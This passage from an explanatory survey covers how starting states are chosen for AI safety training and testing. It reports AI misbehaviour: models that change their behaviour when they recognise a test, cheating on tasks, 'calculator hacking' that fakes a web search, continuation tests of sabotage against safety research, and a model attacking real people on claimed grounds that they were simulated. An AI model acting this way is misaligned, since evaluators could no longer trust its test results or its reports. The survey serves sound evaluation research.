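| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 82.2% | 83.6% | 88.8% | 90.0% |

The disguised requests came without a flawed opening, so the benefit carried over to ordinary starting states. After three rounds in which testers reinserted the flawed reasoning, 97% of answers were still safe with RECAP, compared with 70% with ordinary training.

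The flawed openings probably help partly by keeping more prompts in training. RECAP, like DAPO, drops any group of answers that all score the same. After ordinary training, the 14B model answered 99.0% of openly harmful requests safely, but only 80.5% when its reasoning began badly. If every prompt had these average rates, all eight answers in a group would be safe about 93% of the time from the usual start and 18% of the time from the flawed one. A prompt that would usually be dropped would therefore usually be kept if the reasoning began badly.

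When every harmful request in training came with a bad opening, the model didn't learn to begin reasoning safely on its own, and it scored lower on safety than when only some did. Higher proportions of bad openings also made it refuse more harmless requests. Openings of up to 500 words generally helped, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness declined.

Openings with *safe* reasoning did worse than no openings. The model could earn the reward just by continuing, so it got no practice at correcting itself. In a reverse curriculum, starts close to success help because the agent can't yet reach the goal from anywhere else. This model could already produce safe answers, so safe openings removed the part it needed to learn.

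### Which unsafe states to practise

RECAP takes its flawed reasoning from other models, so the model being trained may practise recovering from mistakes it would never make and get no practice with the ones it does make. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that a model should learn to recover from the unsafe states it currently reaches by itself.

Self-ReSET works as follows:

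1. The model reasons about a training prompt while a separate guard model labels each successive word fragment as safe or unsafe.
2. If two labels in a row are unsafe, the program cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe label and stores the prompt with everything written up to that point.
3. Later episodes begin from these stored states, and the model earns a reward only if its final answer is safe and, for a harmless request, helpful.
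4. When the store is full, new states replace the oldest, so that practice follows the model's current mistakes.

The program doesn't store new failures from episodes that began in the middle of a mistake, which prevents errors from compounding.

Zhang and colleagues trained three models on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts. The table shows the share of safe answers to one set of disguised harmful requests.

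| Model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.5% | 74.9% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 87.8% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8% | 80.2% | 95.1% |

Self-ReSET also had the best scores on the other three sets of disguised requests. Models trained with it gave helpful answers to 96 to 98% of harmless prompts, though Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 98.8% before training to 96.4%. They also scored slightly higher on competition mathematics than the original models. On one set of openly harmful requests, the 7B model gave safe answers 85.1% of the time, slightly less than with ordinary reinforcement learning (86.1%) or RECAP (86.9%). Self-ReSET's developers ran these comparisons, and RECAP's advantage over ordinary training was larger in its own developers' tests.

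A harder test used reasoning in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually. Self-ReSET produced safe answers in only 23.5% of cases with the 7B model and 37% with the Llama model, compared with 2% and 10.5% for RECAP. Practice on a model's own mistakes therefore carried over to some mistakes written by others.

The guard model also limits which starting states Self-ReSET can use. If the guard doesn't detect a kind of unsafe reasoning, the program never stores it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest detectors fitted to each model's own mistakes. Rare failures remain a problem too, because the program can store a mistake only after the model has made it. A mistake that the model makes 1% of the time is as likely as before to be absent from eight attempts. RECAP doesn't require the model to fail first, so a designer could reasonably combine the two sources of starting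 states.

### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

RECAP and Self-ReSET both base the reward on the final answer, so a model can earn the full reward even if it reasons towards something harmful and refuses only at the end. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often a model's reasoning is safe but its answer is not, or the reverse. They count the reasoning as safe if a guard model finds nothing harmful in it, or if in at least one sentence the model recognises the harm and treats it as a reason to refuse, stop or change direction.

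They tested five models on 313 harmful requests, with and without a flawed opening. The table shows three of them.

| Model | Opening | Safe reasoning | Safe answers | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma4-8B | Usual | 89.1% | 99.4% | 5.8% |
| Gemma4-8B | Flawed | 52.1% | 97.4% | 37.4% |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | Usual | 90.7% | 99.4% | 2.6% |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | Flawed | 53.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% |
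| GPT-oss-20B | Usual | 99.0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | Flawed | 97.8% | 98.7% | 1.6% |

Testing only Gemma's answers would have shown almost no effect from the flawed opening. The other two models were inconsistent in roughly a quarter of cases with either opening. Zhou and colleagues call the mismatch "deceptive safety alignment", but their measure detects inconsistency and gives no evidence that a model intends to mislead.

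The same episode can count as a success in one of these studies and a failure in another. Zhang and colleagues measure recovery by counting cases where the guard flags the reasoning as unsafe but the final answer is safe. Zhou and colleagues count such a case as a disagreement unless the model explicitly turns away from the harm during its reasoning. The difference matters if anyone can read the reasoning, which may already contain the harmful information.

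Like RECAP, their own method, SARA, begins half of its training examples with flawed reasoning, but it rewards the model for safe reasoning as well as a safe answer. They report that it greatly reduces disagreement with both kinds of opening and preserves helpfulness. Rewarding the reasoning is also risky, because a model might learn to write sentences that the judge scores highly without changing how it reaches its answer.

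In all of this recovery training, the model's mistake is text, so it can drop a bad line of reasoning without having to undo anything. An agent that has cancelled the wrong booking has to repair the damage, if that is still possible. To practise this, it would need episodes that begin after the cancellation, with the tool environment already in the wrong state, and none of these experiments included any.

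## Choosing the starting states of safety tests

A safety test has its own starting distribution. The tester picks the states in which episodes begin, runs the trained agent from them and counts the failures. How much a test with no failures rules out depends on how many episodes the tester ran and how closely the test's starting states resemble those in deployment.

### What a clean test rules out

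Suppose the agent fails in a fraction p of episodes drawn from the test distribution. The chance that n independent episodes all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n episodes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that distribution is below about 3/n. For 3,000 episodes, this limit is about 0.1%.

The limit holds only if the episodes are independent. Running ten starts 300 times each also makes 3,000 episodes, but they reveal little about how the agent behaves from an eleventh start. The limit also no longer holds if the developer trains the agent on the starts where it failed and then repeats the test with the same starts.

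Deployment needs a further step. Let W be the largest ratio, over all starting states, of a state's probability in deployment to its probability in the test (a density ratio, like the coefficient that measures coverage in training). Each start then contributes at most W times as much to the failure rate in deployment as it does in the test, so

failure rate in deployment ≤ W · 3/n.

With n = 3,000 and W = 50, the limit is 5% of drives. Lowering it back to 0.1% would take 150,000 clean episodes.

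If deployment includes a start that the test never draws, W is infinite and the formula gives no limit. The tester can still treat the missing starts separately. If 10% of the car's drives in January are on snow and the test contains no snow, those drives alone could produce a 10% crash rate, however many tests the car has passed on dry and wet roads.

A tester can keep W low by drawing some of the test's starting states from deployment. If a fifth of the test starts are random draws from real drives, every start is at least a fifth as common in the test as in deployment, so W is at most 5. The tester can use the other four fifths for rare and dangerous starts. But even a low limit applies only to the average, which rare starts hardly affect.

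### Searching for failures with the help of weaker agents

Random testing takes a very large number of trials when failures have to be very rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that the car is worth deploying. By the 3/n rule, it would need 300 million miles without a crash.

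The same problem arises in simulation, where one of their agents had learned to keep a humanoid standing and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need over 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the agent needed to learn the task.

They instead predict which starts are dangerous. The final agent fails too rarely to train a predictor, but earlier versions failed often, and the training run has already recorded those failures. They train a neural network on these records to estimate the chance of failure from the starting state and the agent's stage of training. The tester then draws many random starts, runs the final agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

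They tested the method on the humanoid, which started in a standing pose, and on a simulated racing car, whose starting state was the shape of the track. The first two rows of the table give medians over five agents. The last two rows give the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence.

| Episodes needed | Racing car | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
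| To find a failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure, predicted starts | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, predicted starts | 750 | 15,000 |

Finding a failure and estimating a rate are different tasks. A search that turns up a crash in its fifth episode has not shown that the car crashes one time in five, since the true figure here was nearer one in a thousand. To recover the rate, the tester has to draw starts from a known distribution q and weight each failure by how much q favoured its start:

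estimated rate = (1/n) · Σ [p(x) / q(x)] · C(x).

Here p(x) is how common start x is in deployment, and C(x) is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it didn't. Suppose one drive in 1,000 starts fast on snow. A tester runs 1,000 episodes, draws these starts half the time, and sees the car crash in 20 of the 500 episodes on snow and in no others. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.004%. Random testing would take about 25,000 episodes to produce one such crash.

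The method reduces testing by less when estimating the failure rate (14-fold for the car and 34-fold for the humanoid) than when searching for a failure, because a search needs only one failure, while an estimate must cover every kind. If the predictor wrongly rates a dangerous start as safe, the tester will rarely draw it, and the estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running an ordinary random test, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

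The method also assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. A simpler version, which reran the starts that had caused failures in training, found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents because that agent had learned to handle those starts, though it still fell from others. The search draws only from the agent's training distribution, so it can't find failures outside it.

### Searching through disturbances and edited starts

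Failures also depend on what happens after the start. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to choose disturbances, such as a pedestrian's movements, at every step of a simulation. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a reward with two parts, one for causing a failure and one for using likely disturbances. This reward steers the search toward the most probable failure, because a crash that requires ten rare gusts in a row matters less than one that requires a single ordinary gust.

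*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied this to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions. The search found several categories of near mid-air collisions, which the researchers reported to the developers. Comparisons with the existing system, TCAS, gave them more confidence that ACAS X was safer, and the results became part of the case for certifying it. However, the probability of the most likely path to a collision is not the collision rate, because thousands of less likely paths can have a higher combined probability.

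*MDPFuzz* (2021) searches the starting states themselves. It adapts *fuzzing*, a way of finding software bugs by feeding a program slightly altered inputs. As *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) sets out the procedure, it goes roughly as follows:

1. The program draws a pool of random starts and runs the agent from each. It records the return, how sensitive the result is to small changes in the start, and how familiar the sequence of states was.
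2. It picks a start from the pool, favouring sensitive ones, and alters it at random.
3. It runs the agent from the altered start. If the agent crashes, the program saves that start as a failure.
4. If the agent survives but earns less than before, or passes through an unfamiliar sequence of states, the altered start is a candidate for further changes.

The small changes accumulate, as ACCEL's edits do in training. *MDPFuzz* needs no access to the agent's internals, which suits an outside tester. It also checks each altered start, so the best actions would have avoided every crash it finds. For the car, the braking distance can serve as that check.

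The number of crashes that a fuzzer finds is hard to interpret, because two hundred crashes may all come from variations on one start. A search that finds no crashes doesn't put a limit of 3/n on the failure rate, because its starts depend on one another and aren't drawn from a distribution that the tester can compare with deployment. Rutherford and colleagues' test on the worst of 10,000 random levels avoids part of this problem, since it begins with an ordinary random sample.

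### Tests that begin in real conversations

Users' conversations are a ready source of realistic starting states for testing language models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took random conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details such as names, and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and a grading model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content or lying about using a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release.

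The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Across three of those releases, the forecasts correlated strongly with the real rates (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the forecasts got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases. An existing test made of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour got it right in 7 of 13.

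But for GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers finalized their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, the method was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. It did better mainly where rates had changed a lot. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

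The test set-up, rather than the conversations themselves, was the main cause of that error. Even when GPT-5.4 answered prompts from its own deployment, the rates in the test set-up differed from the real ones. If the set-up had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the mismatch came from generating the test replies with different software, a problem they have since fixed. Reproducing a conversation's starting state therefore takes more than copying its words.

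That is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact servers, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers had a second language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a third model had to tell a real continuation from a simulated one, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

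Sampling from real use keeps W near 1 as long as use doesn't change. But it misses anything absent from the old conversations, which here included business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data. A new model may also attract new kinds of requests.

Simulations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. When they searched for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that an audit would notice anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. After allowing for several kinds at once, they could rule out only those more common than about one in 35,000. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which is the same idea as Uesato and colleagues' weights.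 They also cite several papers from 2025 and 2026 that estimate the rates of rare outputs.

### Tests that begin partway through a bad act

A tester can also start the model just after a rare first step, instead of waiting for the model to take it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models will sabotage AI safety research. In one test, the model gets an ordinary research task and the testers watch for unprompted sabotage. In another, the *continuation* test, the testers start the model partway through a task, after reasoning and actions that begin a sabotage attempt, and check whether it continues the attempt. AISI used these methods on early versions of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and on two models already in use.

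Like RECAP's flawed openings in training, continuation tests make a rare situation common enough to study. They measure a conditional rate, which is how often the model carries on with sabotage that has already begun. Suppose that rate is 10%. If the model would begin sabotage in one task in 100,000, it would begin and carry on in one task in a million. If it would begin in one task in 100, it would do both in one task in 1,000. The test result is 10% in either case. The opening moves may also be ones that the model would never make, in which case carrying on from them is weaker evidence about its own tendencies.

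### Tests that a model can recognise

The starting states of tests can differ from real ones in ways the tester never intended, and a capable model may detect the difference. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests. It classified 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of those in the simulated deployment. The standard tests were recognizable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

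If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, these figures belong in the calculation of W. In one group of tests for scheming, the model took 99.99% of the transcripts to be tests. Starts that it takes to be real therefore make up 0.01% of that group and about 95% of deployment. The ratio of these shares means that W is at least 9,000, so finding no failures in 3,000 episodes would put no useful limit on the failure rate in deployment. For the simulated deployment, the same ratio is about 1.

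Newer models seem more alert to testing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let overseers catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

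A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act on that thought, and the evidence on whether models do is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the test's correct purpose or an incorrect one moved the rate substantially, in opposite directions. A model that recognises a test but guesses its purpose wrongly can therefore look more dangerous than it is.

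The error can also go the other way. In a quick, tentative experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed (57% to 53%). The line revealed part of the test's purpose as well as that it was a test, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. Fable 5.2 also cheated on almost none of peralice's other tempting tasks, yet it exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task. This is what we would expect if the model recognises deliberate temptations, but one coding task is weak evidence.

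*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. Anthropic's report gives little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, so nobody can correct the test results for the effect of this awareness.

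A model can also mistake reality for a test. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence of a real failure even if the model says it thinks it is in a simulation.

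### Whether developer and tester should share a generator

The developer already has a program that generates levels or prompts for training, and an outside tester could use it too. A good simulator takes years of work, which a regulator would otherwise have to repeat. Sharing also makes results comparable. When two cars drive the same levels, the one that crashes less is the better driver on those levels, but if the levels come from different generators, it may only have had easier roads. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) presents a testing framework with interchangeable parts that any manufacturer could adapt.

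The developer may also hold the most realistic data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as an outside tester might. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. They still predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The search method of Uesato and colleagues also depends on the developer, because it uses the failures of weaker agents, which are in the training records.

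But if training and testing share a generator, they also share its omissions. If it leaves out 2% of the starts that occur in deployment, the agent won't have practised from them, and the test won't reveal this however many episodes the tester runs. For example, Florensa and colleagues' robot arm was never moving at the start of an episode, in training or in testing. If a second generator also left out 2% of starts, independently of the first, only 0.04% would be missing from both. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people tend to forget the same things.

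Sharing scenarios between training and testing can also teach the model what a test looks like. The online essay *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a case at Anthropic in which the scenarios for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 closely resembled some that the company had used in training. Over the later stages of training, the share of those test scenarios in which the model said that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80%. This can happen without the developer intending it, because any training that rewards good behaviour in a recognisable kind of scenario encourages the model to learn to recognise such scenarios.

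Sharing makes the most sense for the simulator, the grading and the training records, which are expensive and hard to replace. There is little reason to share the choice of starts. A tester who borrows the car simulator can still, at little cost, set the grip and speed ranges, keep the chosen levels secret until the test is over, and add starts from a source the developer didn't use, such as accident reports. If 300 of 3,000 episodes come from accident reports and all 300 pass, the failure rate on starts of that kind is below about 1%. Testing only with starts from the shared generator might have put no limit on that rate.

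Some starting states are left out of tests because the simulator can't represent them. The simulator that Zhu and colleagues built, for example, has uniform friction, so it can't represent a start on a track where friction varies. To test from such a start, the tester needs a second simulator or a real track.

The remaining episodes can use the same levels for all developers, so that their cars can still be compared. A car that does much better on these common levels than on equally difficult secret ones has probably adapted to the test.
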